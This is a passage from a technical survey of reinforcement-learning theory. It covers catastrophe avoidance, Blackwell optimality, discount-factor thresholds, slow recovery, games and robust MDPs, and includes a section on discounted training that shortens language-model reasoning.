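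For n = 1, the bound on the loss has the same exponent as Kosoy's, 3/4, but it gets much worse as n increases. Halving the bound on the average loss per step requires a horizon 16 times as long for n = 1 and about 4 million times as long for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow only slightly more slowly than T when n is large, and suggest giving the agent some initial data. Their agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, so in effect it must always recognise an unfamiliar situation.

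They also write that Kosoy's bound grows in proportion to the number of states. That number does not appear in the bound. The bound depends explicitly on the number of hypotheses, N, and grows slightly faster than N^(3/2).

Neither result covers an agent that has no one to ask. Plaut and colleagues suggest that such an agent might learn from bad but non-catastrophic experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. A recoverable loss would then serve as a warning of a permanent one. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, which would work only where the two kinds of harm have similar causes.

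### Which policies can an agent identify from data?

An agent that can safely try everything may still be unable to tell which policy is best. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a corridor in which an agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward r per step, or walk H steps to the other end and earn 1 per step from then on. With discount factor γ, staying is worth r/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so walking is better only if γ is above r^(1/H). For r = 0.01 and H = 100, the threshold is about 0.955.

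No action here is catastrophic, because the agent can always start walking later. But an agent that stays forever suffers a loss of order −1. When γ is slightly above the threshold, the two policies have almost the same discounted value, so an algorithm that finds the best value to within some tolerance may choose to stay. Denis proves that for every tolerance there is an environment where this can happen, so a policy can have an almost perfect discounted value and still have a much lower long-run average.

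He tested this on a similar environment with an algorithm called delayed Q-learning, which guarantees a nearly optimal value with high probability. In the first set of runs, the discount factor was less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold of about 0.847, and all five runs settled on the small reward after about 26 billion samples each. In the second set, with a discount factor of 0.85, all five runs found the Blackwell optimal policy after about 100 billion samples each. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't explain this success, because the two policies' values differed by only about 0.0025 at the starting state, well within the guarantee's tolerance of 0.1.

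A higher discount factor increases the difference between the two policies, but the agent has to know how high is enough. Denis proves that the agent can work this out if it knows both rewards and the length of the corridor, but not if it knows only two of these three.

A higher discount factor doesn't solve the problem of exact ties. Ties are why an algorithm can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy solves the nested equations for orders −1 and 0.

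Suppose a machine's earnings vary randomly around fixed averages, and its operator can either run it carefully or postpone a reward. If the only alternative to running it carefully were scratching it, careful running would be the only solution to the two equations, and an algorithm with enough data could certify it. But habitually postponing the reward also solves both equations.

If the postponed reward averages 2 + θ instead of 2, habitual postponement earns 1 + θ/2 per step in the long run, which is better than careful running if θ is positive and worse if θ is negative. Suppose θ is 0 and an algorithm stops after finitely many steps, 99 per cent confident that careful running has the highest gain. If θ had been a trillionth, the data would have looked almost the same, so the algorithm would have behaved almost identically and its answer would have been wrong. If it had chosen postponement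 instead, it would have been wrong for a θ of minus a trillionth. An algorithm that needs 99 per cent confidence therefore can't stop when θ is 0, even though both policies then have the best possible gain and either answer would be correct.

Boone and Tuynman prove that the same thing happens in every communicating MDP where several policies solve the two equations. They take one of these policies and slightly lower the reward of every action it doesn't use. They then give every action a small chance of moving the process to a random state, and adjust the rewards to compensate. The resulting environment can be as close to the original as they like, and the chosen policy is the only one with the best gain in it. A technical condition restricts which policies they can treat this way, but whenever there are several solutions, at least two satisfy it. Since different policies are best in environments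 arbitrarily close to the true one, no finite amount of data can establish which policy is best.

Certifying a gain-optimal policy is therefore possible in exactly the same environments as certifying a Blackwell optimal one, even though the long-run average might seem easier to establish than finer distinctions such as a delay of one step.

Where certification is possible, Boone and Tuynman's algorithm stops once its uncertainty about the environment falls below a safety margin. The margin is smaller when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, when the span of the bias is large, or when the best policy takes a long time to return to its usual states. Slow repairs therefore make a correct policy harder to certify, even though they cause only finite losses.

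Kosoy's agent avoids the problem of ties because its list of hypotheses is finite. The list might include θ = 0 and θ = 0.001 but nothing in between, and the agent can distinguish those two with any desired confidence from a finite amount of data. A longer list can approximate the real environment more closely, but it also raises the bound on regret.

The same limits apply when an agent tries to learn from data whether an action is catastrophic. Suppose the owner of many identical machines wants to know whether a careless step causes wear, and earnings vary with a standard deviation of 1 per step. A million independent observations determine the average to within about 0.002. The owner may then be able to rule out a loss larger than that, but not a smaller one, and even a loss of 0.001 per step forever has order −1. The owner also cannot prove that an observed loss is permanent, because the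 machine might have a one-in-a-billion chance of recovering at each step. Concluding that there is no wear, or that a loss is permanent, requires an assumption about the environment or information from someone who already knows the environment.

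## How patient must an agent be before the ranking governs its choices?

An agent that maximises discounted value avoids every permanent loss only if its horizon is long enough for permanent losses to outweigh the temporary ones it could accept instead. If actions are deterministic and rewards are bounded, a horizon that grows with the cube of the number of states is always enough. If outcomes are random, the necessary horizon can grow exponentially with the number of states.

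### A long repair or slight wear

Suppose the machine develops a fault and its operator has one chance to fix it. An overhaul stops the machine for 10,000 steps and then restores it completely. If the operator ignores the fault, the machine earns 0.001 less per step for ever. The overhaul counts as a breakdown with L = 10,000, which is a loss of order 0. Ignoring the fault counts as wear with δ = 0.001, which is a loss of order −1, so the ranking favours the overhaul.

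| 1−γ | Cost of the breakdown | Cost of the wear |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10^(−4) | 6,321 | 10 |
| 10^(−5) | 9,516 | 100 |
| 10^(−6) | 9,950 | 1,000 |
| 10^(−7) | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| 10^(−8) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At γ = 0.999, the breakdown costs about 1,000 times as much as the wear, so an agent with that discount factor ignores the fault. The overhaul takes up nearly all the income within the agent's 1,000-step horizon. The two costs are equal when 1 − γ^L = δ. For small δ, this happens at about 1−γ = δ/L, which is 10^(−7) here. The wear costs more only when 1−γ is below this value.

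At that crossing point the horizon is 1/δ times as long as the repair, which here means a thousand times as long. Whether that is realistic depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a minute, the repair takes a week and the horizon is 19 years, and a factory owner might well plan that far ahead. If a step is a day, the repair takes 27 years and the horizon is about 27,000 years.

### A threshold for each order

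The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues also use a threshold for each order n, the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is n-discount optimal. A policy that meets the criterion for one order also meets it for all lower orders, so the thresholds never fall as n rises, and none is higher than the Blackwell threshold.

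The threshold for order −1 is the relevant one for permanent losses. When the discount factor is above it, every policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest gain. For the faulty machine, this threshold is about 1 − 10^(−7). An agent with a lower discount factor lets the machine wear, even if it knows the model perfectly and calculates without error.

No single discount factor is high enough for all models. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove this with a deterministic model of two states. In the first state, the agent can wait and receive nothing, or take a reward of −1 to move to the second state, where it receives ε per step forever. Moving is worth −1 + εγ/(1−γ), or −1 + ε/ρ, so it is better than waiting only if the interest rate ρ is below ε, which means γ must be above 1/(1+ε). This threshold approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so any general bound on it must depend on the rewards.

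### Why a policy's own cut-off is not enough

Each Blackwell optimal policy has a cut-off, the discount factor from which it stays optimal up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that solving the problem at a higher discount factor may still produce a policy that is not Blackwell optimal. They found that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had assumed otherwise.

In their example an agent chooses once among three options:

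- Option A pays 1 immediately.
- Option B pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, which is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Option C pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, which is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Nothing more happens after that. Option A is best for γ below 1/4, option B between 1/4 and 1/2, and option A again from 1/2 upwards. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 for A, −2 for B and 8/9 for C, so only A is Blackwell optimal, with a cut-off of 1/2. But at γ = 3/4, C's discounted total is exactly 1, the same as A's, so a program that solves the problem at that discount factor may correctly return C. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 3/4.

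The thresholds in the example also differ by order. The threshold for order −1 is 0, because the rewards soon stop and all three options therefore have a gain of 0. The threshold for order 0 is 3/4, because C's undiscounted total is 1/9 below A's.

All Blackwell optimal policies share the same cut-off, so choosing a different one would not lower it. Their values are rational functions of γ that agree for every γ near 1, and two rational functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

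Above the cut-off, a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal can be discount-optimal only if it exactly ties with one that is. Such ties occur at finitely many discount factors, so a modeller is unlikely to choose one by chance. Finding the cut-off is the greater practical difficulty. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of discount factors chosen in advance, one can construct a model in which the optimal choice switches between two policies at exactly those points. Suppose the switches are at 0.9 and 0.9999. A modeller who tries 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 gets the same policy each time and may conclude that the answer has settled, even though the other policy is Blackwell optimal.

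### A discount factor that is always high enough

A modeller therefore needs a guarantee that the threshold lies below some known number. Allamigeon and colleagues trace the first such guarantee to a 2009 paper by Andersson and Miltersen. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave another for MDPs in 2023, and Allamigeon and colleagues prove much sharper bounds than either. They consider a game between two players with opposite interests, in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. An MDP is the special case with a single player. They assume that the game has N states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. A model is deterministic if M = 1. If some rewards are fractions, multiplying all rewards by a common denominator makes them whole numbers without changing the thresholds.

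The method's first step is to fix one player's policy at a time, which reduces the game to MDPs. A bound that holds for every MDP obtained this way also holds for the game.

Allamigeon and colleagues next compare policies using polynomials in the interest rate ρ with integer coefficients. The sign of each polynomial shows which of two policies has the higher value. Earlier work used a polynomial for every pair of policies, but this method needs only the pairs that differ in a single state. This is enough because some Blackwell optimal policy stops being optimal just above the threshold, and a policy that is not optimal can always be improved by changing its action in one state. The original and changed policies tie at the threshold, so the threshold is a root of their polynomial. These polynomials have degree at most N−1, about half that of the polynomials in earlier work, and their coefficients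 are smaller.

Finally, they use a bound of Cauchy's on how close such a root can be to 0. If no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, the polynomial has no positive root below 1/(2H). This is because the lowest-order nonzero coefficient is a whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1, and when ρ is below 1/(2H) the higher-order terms together are too small to cancel the lowest-order term.

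The result is that the Blackwell threshold, expressed as an interest rate, is at least

1 / (4 W M^(N−1) B),

where B is the largest binomial coefficient in row N+1 of Pascal's triangle and is less than 2^(N+1). This holds for deterministic and stochastic models alike.

The new machine with its four possible starts shows how much the bounds have improved. The model has four states and no randomness, and multiplying its rewards by 100 makes them whole numbers no larger than 600. The formula gives 4 × 600 × 10 = 24,000, so any interest rate below 1/24,000 is low enough. The true threshold is 1/500. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound requires 1−γ to be no more than about 3 × 10^(−48).

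If the model is known, Grand-Clément and Petrik can compute a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time, even with such an extreme discount factor. They use a linear program, whose solution time depends on how many digits its inputs have, and that number grows only polynomially here. But Allamigeon and colleagues note that the effort needed by some methods for unknown models grows like 1/(1−γ)³. For the faulty machine, that would be about 10^21, before any other factors.

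### How chance raises the threshold

In stochastic models the exponential factor M^(N−1) is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with a family of MDPs whose threshold interest rate is at most 1/((2W−1)M^(N−1)). Their agent minimises costs, but the threshold is the same for an agent that maximises rewards.

In that version, an operator can leave a machine idle and earn nothing, or take a bonus of 2W−1. Each bonus has a 1/M chance of starting a chain of accidents, and each further accident also has a 1/M chance of happening. If the chain stops early, the machine returns to where it was. If all N−1 accidents happen in a row, the machine loses 1 per step forever.

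When W = 1, M = 10 and N = 11, each bonus is worth 1 and carries a risk of one in ten billion, so the operator should refuse it only if ρ is below about 10^(−10). An agent with a horizon of a billion steps takes every bonus it can. It is certain to ruin the machine eventually, but this takes about eleven billion steps on average, well beyond its horizon.

Taking every bonus has a gain of −1, and leaving the machine idle has a gain of 0. In this example, the threshold for order −1 is therefore as extreme as the Blackwell threshold. Aiming only to avoid permanent losses, and ignoring finer distinctions, doesn't reduce the patience required.

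Allamigeon and colleagues also bound the thresholds for individual orders in terms of N, W and M. These are the first such bounds for stochastic models where a policy can have several recurrent classes. Earlier ones assumed only one class, which excludes a machine that can either keep working or stay ruined. The new bounds still contain the factor M^(N−1), but for low orders a smaller binomial coefficient can replace B.

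### Deterministic models

When transitions are deterministic, avoiding permanent losses requires far less patience. For N of at least 5, the threshold interest rate for order −1 is at least 1/(4W C(N+1, 3)), where C(N+1, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from N+1. The bound on the horizon therefore grows roughly like WN³, as Zwick and Paterson had already found in 1996. The faulty machine has 10,002 states, and its rewards become whole numbers when multiplied by 1,000. By this formula, a horizon of about 670 trillion steps is enough, but the machine needs only 10 million, or about WN.

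Blackwell optimality can still require much more patience. Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic models in which the necessary horizon exceeds W exp(c(N log N)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any power of N but more slowly than an exponential. In these models an agent can wait and receive nothing, or go round a long loop of positive and negative rewards that add up to zero. The two policies have the same gain and also tie at many later orders, so choosing the worse one causes no permanent loss.

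Such ties can continue for only a limited number of orders. Each further order at which two policies tie adds one to the number of times a certain polynomial vanishes at γ = 1, and a polynomial of degree N with whole-number coefficients of limited size can vanish there only about √N times. Allamigeon and colleagues deduce that comparing orders up to a constant times √(N(1 + log W)) is enough in deterministic models. Their argument gives no improvement for stochastic models, for which they quote N−2 as the general figure. That figure is too low for the two-state job described earlier, but N minus the number of recurrent classes remains a safe limit.

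The table lists the horizons and orders, with different constants all written as c.

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon that always avoids permanent losses | 4W C(N+1, 3) | 4W M^(N−1) B |
| Horizon sometimes needed to avoid them | about WN | (2W−1) M^(N−1) |
| Horizon that always gives Blackwell optimality | exp(c √N log N), for fixed W | 4W M^(N−1) B |
| Horizon sometimes needed for it | W exp(c (N log N)^(1/3)) | (2W−1) M^(N−1) |
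| Highest order to compare | c √(N(1 + log W)) | N minus the number of recurrent classes |

The worst deterministic cases depend on coincidences among the rewards. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) lets an adversary choose the game and its rewards, then adds a little random noise to every reward. With high probability, the horizon needed for Blackwell optimality is then at most polynomial in the size of the game. Such noise would not help the operator who is offered bonuses, because it would change each bonus slightly and leave the one-in-ten-billion risk unchanged.

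### Training language models to reason briefly

The choice of discount factor also matters in training language models to reason briefly before they answer. A checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* expands the value of a policy as

p − p(K−1)(1−γ) + a remainder of order (1−γ)²,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and K is the average length of the correct ones. The priority of accuracy over length, described earlier, holds only if γ is close enough to 1.

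If γ is too low, the model gains by answering hastily. At γ = 0.999, cutting the reasoning from 200 tokens (word fragments) to 100 is worthwhile even if accuracy falls from 100 to 91 per cent. At γ = 0.99999, the same cut is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by less than about 0.1 percentage points.

The experiments used four open models and a standard training method that has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the better answers. The researchers multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They did not count tokens in the final answer, or discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted for the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, partly because the model left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised rapid changes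 to the model, since a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

The table compares models trained with and without discounting. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and length is the mean number of tokens per response.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Length without | Length with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
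| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
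| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.24 percentage points, and rose in the others. The theory doesn't predict the large rises on AMC 2023. Discounted models sometimes generated more answers during training to make up for their shorter responses, and this may have contributed to those rises.

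The researchers chose the discount factor for these models by trial, without calculating a threshold. Among the values that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, they kept the one that gave the shortest responses. The results show that a suitable discount factor existed in each case, but a developer would still have to find it by trial. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

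## What if recovery is possible but extremely slow?

If a ruined machine has any chance of restarting, however small, its loss has order 0 and counts as recoverable. If it has no chance, the loss has order −1 and counts as a catastrophe. For an agent with a given horizon, the two losses can be almost equal, because the difference between them depends on how the restart probability compares with the interest rate.

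### A machine that almost never restarts

Suppose a careless action still earns the present step's income but leaves the machine ruined from the next step onwards. A ruined machine earns 0, and at each step it has a probability ε of working again at the next. Its value R therefore satisfies

R = γ[ε/(1−γ) + (1−ε)R].

Solving for R shows that a ruined machine is worth 1/(1−γ+γε) less than a working one. Since the ruin begins one step after the careless action, the loss from the action is

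γ/(1−γ+γε) = 1/(ρ+ε).

For ε = 0, this is 1/ρ, which has order −1. For any positive ε, it tends to 1/ε as ρ goes to 0, so the loss has order 0. The limit 1/ε is the average number of steps before the machine restarts.

| Interest rate ρ | ε = 0 | ε = 10^(−6) | ε = 10^(−4) | ε = 10^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 100 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 50 |
| 10^(−4) | 10,000 | 9,901 | 5,000 | 99.0 |
| 10^(−6) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 9,901 | 99.99 |
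| 10^(−8) | 100,000,000 | 990,099 | 9,999 | 100 |

At an interest rate of ρ = 10^(−4), the loss from a machine with ε = 10^(−6) is 99 per cent of the loss from permanent ruin. If a step is a day, such a machine takes about 2,700 years to restart on average. In general, the loss is 1/(1+ε/ρ) of the loss from permanent ruin. This share depends only on the ratio of ε to ρ, and is one half when the two are equal.

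The Laurent series of the loss is 1/ε − ρ/ε² + ρ²/ε³ − …, which converges only if the interest rate ρ is below ε. When ρ is above ε, the loss is instead given by the series 1/ρ − ε/ρ² + …, whose first term, 1/ρ, is the loss from a trap.

If ε and ρ shrink together, the order of the loss depends on how fast each one shrinks. If ε = cρ for some constant c, the loss is 1/((1+c)ρ), which has order −1. If ε = ρ^a with a between 0 and 1, the loss has order −a. For example, when ε = √ρ, the loss grows like ρ^(−1/2).

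Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor never takes catastrophic actions, but an action that leaves the machine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of restarting at each step does not count as catastrophic, so the advisor may take it. The theorem's regret bound does reflect slow recovery, because it grows with the loss from the worst non-catastrophic error. If that loss is a million times larger, the agent needs a horizon about a million times as long for the same guarantee.

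### Why the long-run average jumps

The gain of the ruined machine is 1 for every positive ε and 0 at ε = 0. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) uses essentially this example to show that gains can change abruptly. By contrast, discounted value varies continuously with the transition probabilities at any fixed discount factor below 1, as *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) points out. The gain jumps because the order of the limits matters. The normalised value of the ruined machine tends to 1 if ρ goes to 0 while ε is fixed and positive, but to 0 if ε goes to 0 while ρ is fixed and positive. The bias does reflect how slow recovery is, since for a ruined machine it is −1/ε, which falls without limit as ε shrinks.

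A small change in policy can cause the same jump. Suppose a ruined machine restarts only if its operator presses a button. The gain is 1 if the operator presses it with a probability of one in a million at each step, and 0 if the operator never presses it. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make it inefficient to use gradient methods, which improve a policy by small changes.

A small change to a problem is a singular perturbation if the solutions of the changed problem do not approach those of the original as the change shrinks to zero. Let x and y be the long-run shares of time that the machine is working and ruined, under careful running. In the long run, the machine must leave the ruined state as often as it enters it. Careful running never ruins the machine, so εy = 0. For every positive ε this gives y = 0 and x = 1. At ε = 0 the equation becomes 0 = 0, and any split between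 x and y satisfies it.

In matrix terms, the rank of I − P drops from 1 to 0 at ε = 0. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, describe a drop in rank as the main cause of such jumps in earlier work on linear programs, although jumps can also occur without one. They add a constraint from the part of the equations proportional to ε to fix the problem. For the machine, that constraint is y = 0, the information lost at ε = 0.

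Avrachenkov and colleagues also confirm Eitan Altman's 2006 conjecture that the passage from discounted to average reward is a singular perturbation, with 1−γ as the small quantity. A ruined machine that rarely restarts therefore involves two singular perturbations. The matrix ρI + I − P determines its discounted value. The diagonal entry for the ruined state is ρ+ε, so the larger of ρ and ε dominates.

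A working machine may also fail by chance. If it fails with probability aε per step and restarts with probability bε, it works for a share b/(a+b) of the time for any ε > 0, however small. At ε = 0 it stays in its starting state forever. The aggregated chain treats each group of states that the unperturbed chain (ε = 0) never leaves as a single state. *Two queues with random time-limited polling* (2017) states a theorem that, under certain conditions, the long-run distribution is a power series in ε near 0, with terms built from the deviation matrices of the unperturbed and aggregated chains.

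### What an owner can learn by watching

An owner can't prove from finite data that a ruined machine is in a trap rather than a near-trap, but can use the data to put an upper bound on ε. If the owner watches ruined machines for n steps in total and none restarts, ε is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

The data can still give a close estimate of the loss, but only for an agent whose horizon is much shorter than the total time spent watching the machine. If ε is between 0 and 3/n, the loss is between 1/(ρ+3/n) and 1/ρ. After a million steps without a restart, this range is 9,709 to 10,000 for an agent with an interest rate of 10^(−4), so that agent can treat the machine as lost. For an agent with an interest rate of 10^(−8), the range is about 332,000 to 100 million.

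### Certain recovery that takes infinitely long on average

In a finite Markov chain, if recovery is certain, its expected time is finite. With infinitely many states, recovery can be certain and still have an infinite expected time.

Suppose a machine has a damage level of 0, 1, 2 and so on. It earns 1 per step at level 0 and nothing at any other level. A careless action moves it from level 0 to level 1. During repair, the level follows a symmetric random walk, rising or falling by one at each step with equal probability, until it returns to 0.

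Let T be the number of steps the machine takes to get from level 1 to level 0, and let φ = E[γ^T]. After one step it is either at level 0 or at level 2, and from level 2 it must descend one level twice. Hence

φ = γ(½ + ½φ²), which gives φ = (1 − √(1−γ²))/γ.

The other root of the equation is above 1, so it can't be the expected value of γ^T. The machine earns nothing for T steps, beginning at the next one, so the expected loss is

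γ(1−φ)/(1−γ) = √((1+γ)/(1−γ)) − 1.

As γ approaches 1, φ also approaches 1, so the machine recovers with probability 1. But the loss grows without limit, like √2·(1−γ)^(−1/2), so its order is −1/2. The loss is 13.1 at γ = 0.99, 140 at γ = 0.9999 and 1,413 at γ = 0.999999, where the loss from permanent ruin would be almost a million.

Half of these machines recover in a single step. About 0.8 per cent are still broken after 10,000 steps, and 0.08 per cent after a million. These rare, very long repairs make the average recovery time infinite.

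By Kosoy's criterion, the careless action is not catastrophic, because the share of income it loses tends to zero. But it is worse than a scratch of any size for a patient enough agent. Permanent wear is worse still, and with δ = 0.01 it loses more income than the careless action once the horizon exceeds about 20,000 steps.

Other recovery times produce other orders. If the probability that the machine is still broken after n steps falls like n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the loss has order a−1. The random walk is the case a = ½.

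A real machine has some worst level of damage. If that level is 1,000 and repair from there always succeeds, the average recovery from level 1 takes 1,999 steps and the loss has order 0. But the limit affects the walk only after roughly a million steps, so at much shorter horizons the loss still grows like the square root of the horizon.

### When whole-number orders survive with infinitely many states

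Hordijk and Sladký, in *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming*, give conditions that exclude such repairs. One chooses a central state, such as level 0, and a function y₀ that in each state is at least 1 and at least as large as any reward available there. Then y₁(i) is the largest expected total of y₀ that any stationary policy can accumulate on the way from state i to the central state. The function y₂ is defined from y₁ in the same way, and so on. All these totals must be finite, and some continuity requirements must also hold.

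If no reward exceeds 1 in size, we can take y₀ = 1, and y₁ is then the longest expected time to reach the central state. For the random walk, this time is infinite from level 1, so the condition already fails at y₁. Many queues satisfy the condition. When y₀ grows in proportion to the length of the queue, y₁ grows like the square of the length and y₂ like the cube, but all are finite at any given length.

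Under these conditions, Hordijk and Sladký obtain the series up to any chosen order, with a remainder that is small by comparison. For the complete series they also require bounded rewards and the Doeblin condition, which roughly means that from any starting state, the process has at least some fixed chance of reaching the central state within a fixed number of steps. For example, a model might contain ruined machines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where machine i restarts with probability 1/i per step. Every expected recovery time is finite, but the series for machine i converges only if ρ is below 1/i, so no single interest rate is low enough for all of them.

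Their conditions also make the optimal gain the same from every state, which excludes catastrophic actions. *Denumerable semi-Markov decision chains with small interest rates* (1991) allows unbounded rewards and several closed sets of states, which the process can't leave, and its analysis still relies on a Laurent series. So infinite models can have traps and still have whole-number orders, as long as the other conditions keep recovery fast enough.

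### Why games produce fractional powers

Fractional orders can also arise with finitely many states if the agent faces an opponent. Suppose an owner wants to move a machine past a thief who can strike only once. At each step, the owner either goes or waits, while the thief either strikes or waits, and neither sees the other's choice in advance.

If the owner goes while the thief waits, the machine arrives safely and earns 1 per step forever. It earns the same if the thief strikes while the owner waits, because the danger is then over. If the owner goes just as the thief strikes, the machine is lost and earns nothing. If both wait, the machine earns 0 at this step and they face the same choice again.

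Let v be the normalised value that the owner can guarantee, and let p be the probability of going. Against a strike, the owner gets 1−p. Against waiting, the owner gets p + (1−p)γv. The best p makes these equal, so v = 1−p and

γv² − 2v + 1 = 0, which gives v = 1/(1 + √(1−γ)).

The owner's discounted loss compared with a safe arrival grows like (1−γ)^(−1/2). At γ = 0.9999, the owner goes with about 1 per cent probability at each step and loses about 99 steps' income on average.

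In an MDP, a fixed policy's value solves linear equations, so it is a ratio of polynomials in γ and expands in whole powers. In the game, the owner's best mixture depends on the value of continuing, which depends on the mixture, so the equation is quadratic. When only one player acts in each state, as in the games used for the threshold bounds, neither player needs to randomise and the powers stay whole.

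In *The Asymptotic Solution of a Recursion Equation Occurring in Stochastic Games*, Bewley and Kohlberg prove that, in two-player games with opposed interests, a series in a fractional power of n approximates the value of n rounds with an error of order log n at most. Their proof relies on Tarski's principle for real closed fields. Under this principle, any statement of elementary algebra that holds for the real numbers also holds in every number system where positive numbers have square roots and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Series in fractional powers of ρ form such a system, but ratios of polynomials in ρ don't, because ρ has no square root among them.

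### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities can take any value in an uncertainty set, and each policy is evaluated by its worst case over that set. If a ruined machine's restart probability could be anything from 0 to 0.01, the worst case is 0 and the ruin counts as permanent. If the range starts at 0.001 instead, the worst-case loss tends to 1,000 and has order 0.

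The worst case need not exist for the long-run average. In an example from Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, a process earns 0 until it leaves its first state, which happens with probability α at each step. When it leaves, it ends in a state that costs 1 per step for ever, with a probability of at most 1−α, or otherwise in one that earns 0 for ever. The opponent chooses α. For small positive α the average can be close to −1, but at α = 0 the process never leaves and the average is 0. With discounting, the opponent's best α is close to √(1−γ), and substituting it gives a value of

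−1/(1−γ) + 2/√(1−γ) − 2 + …

A half-order term therefore appears in a model with three states and a single action.

Whether a Blackwell optimal policy exists depends on the uncertainty set. In an sa-rectangular model, the opponent chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if the set is closed, some stationary, deterministic policy has the best worst-case gain, but a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. In their counterexample, the boundaries of the uncertainty sets for two actions cross infinitely often, so the better action keeps changing as γ approaches 1. The loss from choosing the wrong action is small, however, and by their formulas it shrinks like √(1−γ).

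Blackwell optimal policies exist in sa-rectangular models if the uncertainty set is "definable", which roughly means that polynomials and exponentials can describe it. This covers nearly all the sets researchers use, including those that limit the distance from an estimated distribution by standard measures such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves existence for r-rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities are mixtures of shared factors that the opponent chooses separately.

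In an s-rectangular model, a single choice by the opponent can affect several actions in the same state, and the agent may need to randomise. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example in which the best probability of taking one of two actions is 1 − 1/(2γ). Because this probability changes with γ, no policy is Blackwell optimal. An agent that always uses the limiting probability of one half loses 0.5 at every such γ, which is a loss of order 0. Some other s-rectangular models do not even have a gain-optimal policy.

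Allowing for error in the probabilities can also remove the distinction between working and ruined states. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for uncertainty sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance, any positive radius makes the optimal worst-case gain the same from every state. If a machine can be ruined, the opponent can add a tiny risk of ruin to every step of careful running. The worst-case gain is then 0 whether the machine is working or ruined, so ruining it is no longer catastrophic by that measure.

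### Possible repairs

A modeller could avoid the jump by fixing a time scale. For example, they could choose a discount factor and call an action catastrophic if it costs more than half of all future income at that factor. Ruining a machine then counts as catastrophic roughly when ε is below ρ. But the modeller has to justify the discount factor, which taking the limit was meant to make unnecessary. Large temporary losses would also count as catastrophic, such as a scratch that costs 60 when γ = 0.99.

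Another option is to exclude tiny probabilities by assuming that every transition probability is either 0 or at least some δ. Wang and Atia show that a robust model then has a finite gain and bias, which some closed uncertainty sets do not allow. The assumption also suggests how large an uncertainty set may be. If the estimated restart probability is 1 per cent, a set based on KL divergence with a radius below about 0.01 can't contain a model in which the machine never restarts.

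Under this assumption, we must treat a machine whose restart probability is below δ either as a trap or as quicker to recover than it is. Even with a minimum probability for each step, the whole recovery can be slow, because a restart may require many unlikely successes in a row, just as ruin required a chain of accidents in the earlier bonus example.

A modeller could instead grade losses by their expected recovery time, so that a machine with ε = 10^(−12) ranks close to permanent ruin. This blurs the line between catastrophe and mistake. The average can also mislead, as in the random walk, where half the machines recover in one step. Recovery time also doesn't measure the size of the loss. A machine that runs at 99 per cent for a million steps loses as much as one that stops for 10,000 steps.

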